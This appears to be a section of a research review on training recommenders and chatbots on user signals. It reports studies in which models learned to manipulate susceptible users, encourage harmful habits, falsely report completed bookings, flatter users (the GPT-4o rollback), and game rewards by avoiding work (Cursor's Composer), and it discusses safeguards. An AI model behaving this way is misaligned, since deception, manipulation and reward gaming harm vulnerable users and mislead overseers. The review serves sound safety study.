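Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate influence could easily do harm. They treat users' preferences as delicate. Their method scores each action as though preferences had developed under some baseline, such as random recommendations, regardless of how the action actually affected those preferences. The system is therefore not rewarded for changing users' preferences, but it can still respond to users whose preferences have changed.

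They illustrate this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A short path is worth 10 and a long path is worth 1, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained with the new method takes the long path, because its score is calculated as if the person had stayed put. But if the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short path.

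In the news simulation, three versions of this method reduced the drift in users' interests but did not stop it, and they lost little accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive to change users makes a system safe only if people are "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm them. People may not be stable in this sense when a system is accurate and shows them only what they already like.

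Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest using long-term learning only for the interests of other groups, such as content creators, and having the part that serves users optimise only for the short term. But a system that maximises creators' income over several months would still gain if viewers came to prefer those creators, so the diagram would still contain a path from recommendations through users' preferences to the reward.

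### What researchers have shown on real platforms

The experiment on X showed that a deployed recommender can change its users, but not that the algorithm scored higher because of it.

Platforms have also begun to credit recommendations for what users do later. Wang and colleagues describe a system, now running in several parts of Pinterest, that rewards items for saves and downloads later in a session. Another reward doubles the training weight of items that a user engages with and that are unlike all their established interests. In a live test, this raised the proportion of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest by 0.18% and time spent by 0.15%.

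This is evidence that real systems can meet the requirement for later credit, but not that they learn a strategy to manipulate people. Pinterest's models learn to predict sequences of behaviour from past records and do not use trial and error to find ways to change users. The users may also have already had the additional interests. And because engineers chose to reward new interests, any broadening of users' tastes was something they specified.

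Researchers have not shown that any deployed recommender has learned to change its users' preferences because the change raises its score. All the demonstrations come from simulations in which the researchers decided how users would react. The lack of a real-world demonstration is weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because outsiders cannot retrain a platform's ranker, and ordinary engagement figures would look the same whether a system had satisfied people's tastes or changed them.

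A platform could test whether a ranker learns to change its users' preferences by training two long-term rankers that are identical except that only one gets credit for reward obtained through such changes. It would assign each ranker to a randomly chosen group of users for several months, then give both groups the same neutral feed and compare what they chose. A difference would show that the credit had affected people's tastes. The platform would then have to check whether the credited ranker had given up immediate engagement to show the items that changed those tastes, as the simulated news recommender did when it showed left-wing users right-wing articles.

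## Training chatbots on simulated user approval

The simulated recommenders in the previous section could influence people only by choosing items from a fixed list. A chatbot writes its own replies, so training it on people's approval can lead to flattery, false reassurance or any other text that wins approval.

### From a rating to a training signal

A chatbot begins as a base model, which developers have trained only to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They then fine-tune it on example answers and train it further on people's judgements, stages that together make up post-training. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid annotators compare two answers to the same prompt. A separate reward model learns to give each answer a score r, so that

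P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If annotators prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, for example, A's score should be one point higher than B's. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Users rarely compare answers, but some rate a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) can train a chatbot directly on these ratings, making approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

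User ratings cost the company nothing, and they come from the people the chatbot is supposed to help. But users may badly want a particular answer, and they have often told the chatbot a good deal about themselves. Annotators usually have no stake in the answer, and the chatbot has no information about who will rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a trick to win approval therefore has to work on annotators on average, but can depend on who the user is when users give the ratings.

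*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta used annotators' preferences as the main reward when training chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, because user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. Meta also predicted which replies would get a thumbs-up or keep the user talking, but in the end used those predictions only to select training examples.

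### Rewarding a simulated thumbs-up

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and trained it repeatedly on ratings from simulated users. Each round had four steps:

1. The model replied to a batch of new opening prompts, which another language model had written.
2. A language model playing the user rated each conversation from 1 to 10.
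3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Out of 160 conversations, that meant ten of each.
4. KTO adjusted the model to fit these examples, and the adjusted model began the next round.

The researchers prepared about 128,000 opening prompts in 28 sub-environments, which are narrower topics such as gambling or flight booking, within four settings:

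| Setting | Sub-environments | Opening prompts | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: the user describes a problem such as gambling or drinking | 12 | 76,800 | Encourage the harmful habit |
| Booking assistance: an error that the user cannot see stops a booking | 4 | 12,800 | Report a completed booking, or put the user off booking |
| Action advice: the user wonders whether to try something harmful | 8 | 25,600 | Leave out the risks |
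| Political questions: the user's wording reveals an opinion | 4 | 12,800 | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model gave almost no harmful replies except in some action-advice conversations, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme.

In the booking setting, simulated users tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned the error and high ones when it said the booking had gone through. The conversation ended before a customer could have turned up at the airport without a ticket, so the consequences of the false report never affected the model's rating. The researchers chose settings in which they expected bad behaviour to earn approval, so the experiment shows what such an incentive can produce but doesn't measure how often the incentive occurs.

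Williams and colleagues also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, though it often also included plans to manipulate them. The model had not written out its reasoning during training, so training had changed its explanations without directly rewarding them.

### One susceptible user in fifty

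In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This is implausible for therapy, where many people would prefer a difficult truth to encouragement of a habit they know is harmful. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Susceptible users, described in their profiles as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, approved of encouragement of harmful habits. The other users, described as independent, approved of sound advice.

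Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Suppose a susceptible user rates encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while other users rate them 2 and 8. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average rating of 7.92. Encouraging only the susceptible 2% raises the average to 8.02, and encouraging everyone lowers it to 2.14. Treating the two groups differently therefore earns the highest average, and an operator who watched only that average would barely notice the change.

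In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers argue that the number of susceptible users in the data matters more than their share. This is plausible, and it makes the result more worrying for large services. If a company had 100 million rated conversations and 2% involved susceptible users, it would have two million such examples. A reviewer who read 50 of the conversations at random would still have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

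### Safeguards that fell short

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety-training data into every round of training. This had little effect on harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when the safety data made up three-quarters of the total.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that turned the removed conversations into negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked reliably. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped claiming bookings it had not made and learned to discourage users from booking at all. A customer who wanted film festival tickets might hear that watching so many subtitled films would be tiring. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because removing one behaviour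 leaves the incentive that produced it.

The filter failed in booking assistance and action advice because it missed the subtler behaviour. In therapy talk and political questions, it caught most harmful conversations, but training on the borderline ones that remained still made the model harmful. If mildly indulgent replies consistently get better ratings than firm ones, training can make the model more indulgent than any example in its data.

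Standard tests largely failed to detect the problem. The researchers ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and the trained models often scored about the same as the original model. When 2% of therapy users were susceptible, the scores did not change. Adding safety data improved the scores but mostly left the harm in therapy conversations in place.

These tests include no sign that the user is susceptible, so a model that behaves badly only with susceptible users can pass them. When a reader of the blog post proposed including each user's stored profile in the tests, the researchers replied that this would probably catch some of the harmful behaviour but not all.

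### Would it happen in a real product?

Williams and colleagues found similar harm in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, so the problem is not limited to models as small as Llama-3-8B. More capable models might still be better at holding on to their safety training. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters in adapted versions of three of the settings. Larger models exploited susceptible users less in therapy talk (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more in action advice (0.81) and political questions (0.72). Size alone therefore offers no general protection, though even the largest of these models is far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

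The training method matters too. Williams and colleagues trained on the ten highest-rated of 160 conversations, so even a rare harmful reply could become a training example if it earned a high rating. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt, which mainly reinforces what the model already tends to write. They conclude that this gives a safety-trained model some protection. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more likely in the long run, because better training methods should find high-scoring manipulation more easily.

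The simulated raters are a more serious weakness. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing users with 451 real people, and the simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were also more polite and asked more questions. The result of Williams and colleagues depends on whether real people would prefer the harmful reply to the sound one. Overly generous ratings alone would not change that result, because adding two points to every rating leaves the same conversations at the top and bottom.

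Williams and colleagues reply that some users surely would, because people like validation, judge advice before they see its consequences and cannot see everything a chatbot does. They add that, given the 2% result, a small minority would be enough. They did not test this on real users, partly for ethical reasons, but they cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions.

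Another possible objection is that the profiles made it too obvious which users to exploit, so the researchers varied the clues. In these tests, half of the users were susceptible. When the only clue was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target the susceptible users even faster than before. When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to distinguish them by their later messages and made more mistakes, giving harmful replies to 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the others.

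This is good evidence against the claim that the word "gullible" caused the result. But the researchers do not report a test that combines these subtler clues with a susceptible minority of only 2%, the case closest to a real service. The experiments show that training on user approval can produce targeted manipulation if some users reward it and the model can recognise them. It is unknown how often a real product meets both conditions.

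### How preference training amplifies agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. ChatGPT behaved this way after the GPT-4o update. Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy comes from training on people's preferences or from an earlier stage of training.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes it worse. They assume that training maximises the reward r, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal result gives answer y to prompt x with probability

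π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

Here π₀ is the starting model's probability for that answer, β is how hard training pushes towards reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If A is 1 when an answer endorses a false belief in the prompt and 0 when it does not, training changes the rate of endorsement by

Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when endorsing answers tend to have higher values of e^(βr) than correcting ones.

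Suppose raters consider all endorsing answers to a prompt equally good, and all correcting answers equally good, but prefer an endorsing answer to a correcting one 60% of the time. Under the reward model's formula, endorsing answers score higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.5 to the power β. A model that endorsed the false belief 20% of the time before training would do so 27% of the time afterwards at β = 1 and 65% at β = 5. If raters instead preferred correction 60% of the time, the rate at β = 5 would fall to 3%. Training can thus turn a mild bias among raters into a strong one in the model, but it would not make a model endorse the belief if it never did so before.

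How strongly raters prefer one answer to another also matters. Suppose there are ten correcting answers, and an endorsing answer beats nine of them 60% of the time each but beats the tenth only 1% of the time. The endorsing answer wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its score is slightly below the correcting answers' average, so weak training would reduce sycophancy.

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took a set of questions in which the user suggested something false, and generated 64 answers endorsing the falsehood and 64 correcting it for each question. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where endorsing answers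 had the higher average score and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

Shapira and colleagues also propose correcting this by subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that endorse a user's false belief. In the 60% example, a penalty of 0.41 would keep the rate at 20%. They did not train a model with the penalty, which requires a reliable way to detect both what the user believes and that the belief is false.

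### Agreement before preference training

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (October 2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues looked for sycophancy at each stage of training. They tested 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five families of open models. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers.

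The study separated two quantities that earlier research had often mixed. A model's lead is how strongly it favours its own answer over the suggested one, measured in log-odds. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. A push of 2 overturns an answer with a lead of 1 but not one with a lead of 5. Post-training made leads two to twenty times larger, so a finished chatbot may change its answer less often than its base model even when the push is the same.

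Every base model already shifted towards the suggested answer, and generally shifted more for a professor than for a stranger who was usually wrong. Across ten comparisons of this kind on four datasets, the difference had the same direction in the base model and its finished version in 196 of 200 cases. But mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's statement, so some of the shift is not deference.

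After a model had answered correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers, but post-trained models abandoned more than half of their least certain answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. When the reply named a wrong alternative, post-trained models switched to it in 61–100% of cases, compared with 12–52% when the same suggestion came before the question.

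This behaviour was already present after fine-tuning on example answers, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu-3 family, while in the OLMo-2 family it increased at every stage. The main tests covered only two-turn conversations and models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results might differ in longer arguments with larger models.

### Preference data and user profiles

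Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined the human ratings themselves. An automated grader judged how far each answer agreed with the user and whether agreement was appropriate, since agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy. The table compares the answer that people preferred with the alternative:

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
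|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters often preferred agreement most strongly when the user was right. When users made invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

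Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreeable answers weak and doubt that annotators broadly teach models to flatter. But a weak preference in the data may still have a strong effect on the model. Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, almost the same as the 60% in the example above, where strong training more than tripled the rate of endorsement. The comparison is rough because the 59% includes many cases in which the user was right.

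Ratings from an AI judge can have a similar effect. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the instructions emphasised these values and 36.9% when they suppressed them. The researchers had chosen the 20 values because they were likely to produce this result. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

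A chatbot can also become more sycophantic without further training. Placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. The profiles and questions were synthetic, so these figures do not measure how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

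### Reconciling the accounts

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways of measuring it and found no study that examined whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. Yao and colleagues count changed answers to multiple-choice questions, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues count failures to challenge a doubtful claim, so their percentages are not comparable.

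The findings on sycophancy are more compatible than the competing claims that it has a single origin. Base models already shift towards a claim in the prompt, and preference training can amplify this tendency. The mathematics explains why that training can also reduce sycophancy, as it did in Tülu-3, but not why models give in to users in conversation after fine-tuning on example answers alone. A developer who corrected only the reward would not address that source of sycophancy or the effect of user profiles.

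The most important open question about training on user approval is whether people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that they do, because the person who holds a false belief is then the one judging the answer that corrects it. A developer could test this by collecting ratings of the same answers from the people who wrote the questions and from independent annotators, training one model on each set of ratings, and comparing how often the two models endorse false beliefs.

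## Deployed models trained on live user signals

Williams and colleagues used simulated ratings, but several companies have trained or selected models using signals from real users, and some have published accounts of what went wrong. The best-known case is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the April update, explains how the company updates ChatGPT. Staff test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them into one new model. During reinforcement learning, the model's reward is based on a weighted mix of signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed ChatGPT's memory and used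 more recent data.

The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model in what it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said this one felt slightly off, though they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages it. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

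The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

These events are well established, but their cause is less certain. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed. It believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings had probably added to the sycophancy because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change in behaviour that reward caused.

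Several changes can together cause a problem that none of them would cause alone, so testing each change separately would miss it. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point less than a candid one, and three changes each raise the flattering answer's score by 0.4. Any two of them still leave it 0.2 behind, but all three put it 0.2 ahead, so training starts to favour it.

OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Calacci (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested models with two weeks of real conversation history from 38 people. Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in overly agreeable answers, including a 45% rise for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Memory is a plausible contributor to the sycophancy in the April update, but these results do not show what effect it had there.

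Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (New York Times, 2025). Four employees said that users in the A/B tests preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the model was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. After the rollback, according to the article, staff traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked, which is a firmer conclusion than the one OpenAI published.

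The rollback solved only part of the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version, which OpenAI kept because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI may not have specified the flattery in that version at first, but the flattery became partly a choice once the company knew about it and kept the model, like Facebook's decision in 2021 to use a weaker remedy.

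The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Altman had been receiving emails about strange, intense conversations since March, so the thumbs reward added in April cannot explain all of them. Case reports cannot show how often the chatbot caused a crisis and how often someone who was already unwell turned to it.

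OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

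### Coding assistants that learn from edits

Programmers can often check an assistant's work by running it, so their reactions should be better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up for personal advice. Cursor, an AI coding tool, has trained two models on such reactions. The simpler one, Tab, suggests an edit while the programmer types, and the programmer presses a key to accept it.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

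0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing nothing when p is below 25%. Cursor released a new version to users every 1.5 to 2 hours so that each round of training could use reactions to the latest model. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers would have accepted about as many suggestions as before.

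Composer, Cursor's second model, carries out whole requests by reading files, running commands and editing code. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company trains it on live use:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' sessions with the current version.
2. It converts users' reactions into rewards.
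3. Training adjusts the model's parameters to earn more reward.
4. The new version goes through a set of automated tests, and Cursor releases it if it has not become significantly worse.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues do not give the size or length of the tests.

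Cursor also describes two cases of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the training signal in a way that defeats its purpose. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. When Composer failed a hard task using only valid calls, it was penalised and became less likely to try such tasks in the same way again. Failures with an invalid call brought no penalty, so training made invalid calls relatively more likely on tasks that Composer would probably fail.

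Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of success. Attempting the task earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, which is worse than the zero from making a broken call and having the example discarded. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, so attempting the task would be better. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed the problem.

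The second case involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid losing reward for a risky edit by asking a question instead. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, which Jackson and colleagues do not describe, the reward never went back to favouring edits. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if staff had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

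In both cases, Composer could avoid a penalty by not doing the work. Tab can also avoid one by showing nothing, which earns zero, but its designers deliberately set the point at which that becomes the better choice.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught with live users than in a simulation, because people who are trying to get work done will complain. This is reasonable for obvious failures such as a broken tool call, but an edit with a hidden security flaw might stay in the code for months while the reward counted it as a success. However, Cursor reported that training a later version, Composer 2.5, on large numbers of synthetic coding tasks could also cause unexpected reward hacking.

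Tencent's code-completion tool uses a slower signal. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) wait until a programmer has finished with a section of code, then train the model to suggest what the programmer left there. Another language model first trims this code to the length of a useful suggestion and filters out errors, passwords and other unsuitable material. Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the higher acceptance rate did not come just from making fewer suggestions.

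The figures compare the same service at different times, and the team kept improving its methods in between, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from any one part of the system. The signal is also imperfect because programmers sometimes leave quick hacks in place, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. A programmer might also accept a plausible but flawed suggestion, which would then become a training example for the next model.

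### Hearts, long conversations and shopping searches

Chatbot companies have tried signals that are easier to collect but further from the user's goal. Chai runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained reward models on the behaviour of the app's users (*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, 2023). The chatbot wrote four possible replies, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted reward, without changing the chatbot's parameters. The best version made conversations up to 70% longer.

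A 30-day test compared three reward models with no reward model at all:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Irvine and colleagues tested three reward models, and the one that lengthened conversations most increased retention least. An operator that judged success by conversation length would have chosen that model. The test measured only use and ratings, so it cannot show whether any version was good for users.

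Meta used a different signal for its Meta AI chatbot, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users can mark a reply with a heart, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each:

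| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the version with the largest weight, hearts rose from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. The tone became more cheerful, and the biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. But both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and the version with the largest weight sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to users who had not asked to leave. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model had learned this correlation, and training the chatbot on its predictions produced more goodbyes.

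A reward for conversation length would favour almost the opposite behaviour, because it rewards keeping people talking rather than ending the conversation. Both signals are plausible measures of satisfaction, but someone who wants help with a problem may need neither to be kept talking nor to have the conversation ended.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score from Meta's reward model had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts, so poor prediction was not the problem. Han and colleagues recommend using the score to screen new models, but only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because it mainly measures positive tone. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply is already helpful, so that a gain in hearts can't make up for a loss of helpfulness.

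One reason for choosing hearts was that people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. But satisfaction might lead users both to give hearts and to return, in which case the extra hearts a model gets by saying goodbye would not make anyone more likely to come back.

Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, suggests searches on its home page before the user types anything. *AIGQ* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that writes these suggestions. Its reward depends partly on a separate ranking model's estimate of how likely the user is to click. Taobao retrains the ranking model on new clicks every day, then trains the language model further with reinforcement learning against the updated predictions. The two models therefore adapt to each other, because the language model influences which suggestions people see, and their clicks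 train the ranking model that scores the language model's next suggestions.

The click reward is capped, so raising a suggestion's predicted click rate past a certain point earns no further reward. Other parts of the reward favour suggestions that resemble good earlier ones and penalise repetition. In a 30-day A/B test, the system raised orders by 10.31% and the share of users who returned within a week by 3.73%. In a separate ten-day test, daily reinforcement learning increased the click rate.

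The rise in orders suggests that the searches were useful to shoppers, although it came from the whole system, not just the daily updates. The evidence for the daily updates is weaker, because they train for a higher click rate and ten days is too short to show whether people's choices gradually narrow. In offline tests, Xu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reduced the number of product categories among the suggestions from 7.5 to 6.7 in one version of the model and from 10.3 to 9.8 in another.

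### How the cases differ

The risk in each case depends on how closely the signal tracks the user's goal, how soon harm shows, who can see it and how often the company updates the model. The first three columns of ratings below are judgements based on how people use each product:

| System | How closely the signal tracks the goal | When harm would show | Who could see it | Time between updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
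| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Loosely | Days to months | Often relatives or doctors before the user | Two to three months |
| Cursor's Composer | Fairly closely | Minutes for broken code, months for hidden flaws | Programmers and their colleagues | As little as five hours |
| Tencent's code completion | Fairly closely | Minutes to months | Programmers and their colleagues | Not reported |
| Chai | Loosely | Weeks to months | The user, relatives | No continuous updates |
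| Meta AI | Loosely | At once for needless goodbyes, later for bad advice | The user, for goodbyes | Not reported |
| Taobao | Moderately | Seconds for a useless suggestion, weeks for regretted purchases | The shopper | One day |

The number of updates made before a harm becomes visible matters more than the speed of updating. ChatGPT had far fewer updates than Composer, yet it had the most serious reported harm. A programmer usually reacts to one of Composer's edits within an hour, so Cursor can learn of an obvious fault before the next version. But if a security flaw takes 90 days to be noticed, Cursor could by then have released as many as 432 versions, all trained on data that counted the flawed code as a success.

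The user's ability to see the outcome may matter even more. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports a simulation of nightly training in which 80% of the examples a model learned from were failures. Customers had thanked the model for these because they could not see that it had failed. People who ask a chatbot for personal advice are often in a similar position. They can tell at once whether an answer is kind, but may need months to find out whether it was right. When OpenAI released GPT-5, a less validating model, in August 2025, experts considered it safer, but some users complained that it was cold. Thumbs-down ratings from those users would have counted against the improvement.

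Serious harm can also be too rare for an ordinary A/B test to detect. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test with 100,000 people per version, about 70 people in each group would show such signs. If the new version raised its group's number by a fifth, to 84, the difference could easily be due to chance. The company would also have to look for such signs, and in early 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress.

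### Safeguards for live training

A delayed signal is most useful when the delay gives people time to discover whether something worked. Code that is still in use after a month has probably survived testing and review by colleagues. Jackson and colleagues expect that as Composer takes on longer tasks, feedback will become rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. But it also becomes harder to work out what earned the reward. Dong and colleagues expect this problem when programming tasks last for days or weeks and many suggestions contribute to the final code.

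Delaying the measurement of feedback is not enough for chatbots. The withdrawn GPT-4o update did well on users' daily return, so rewarding the model for bringing people back might have made its sycophancy worse. A longer horizon also gives a chatbot more opportunity to earn reward by making people depend on it, as in Oberman's model of advice. OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction could therefore help or harm, depending on how OpenAI measures it. Asking people a month later whether the advice had worked out would be better than counting their visits, though fewer people would answer.

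Held-out measures, which the company neither trains on nor uses to choose between versions, can reveal a problem that the reward encourages, as the count of goodbyes did at Meta and the rate of edits did at Cursor. Their main weakness is that someone has to think of the right measure. Meta's researchers found the goodbyes by reading conversations, and ChatGPT's testers sensed that something was wrong before OpenAI had measured it. Having people regularly read conversations without knowing which version scored best would complement automated tests.

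Held-out tests also lose value if a team keeps adjusting a model until it passes. Suppose a test catches a harmful model 95% of the time, and the team submits 20 slightly different versions that are equally harmful. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A company could reduce this risk by keeping some tests secret from the team that trains the model and replacing them regularly.

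A company can miss a gradual change if it compares each version of a model only with the previous one. A company that updates its model every five hours could release 144 versions in 30 days. If each were 0.5% more sycophantic than the last, no single comparison would be likely to detect the increase, but sycophancy would double in a month. The company should also compare new versions with a fixed older one, and keep a small random group of users on the older version for several months to measure slower effects.

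Slower updates would leave more time for such checks, but they would also mean training on older data. Jackson and colleagues release versions quickly so that the training data come from the model they are training. They warn that training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. As a compromise, a company could release frequent updates to a small share of users and give everyone else only versions that have passed longer tests. The small group would still have to supply enough data for training, because Cursor needs large batches to make progress. Its members should be volunteers, since they would bear more of the risk.

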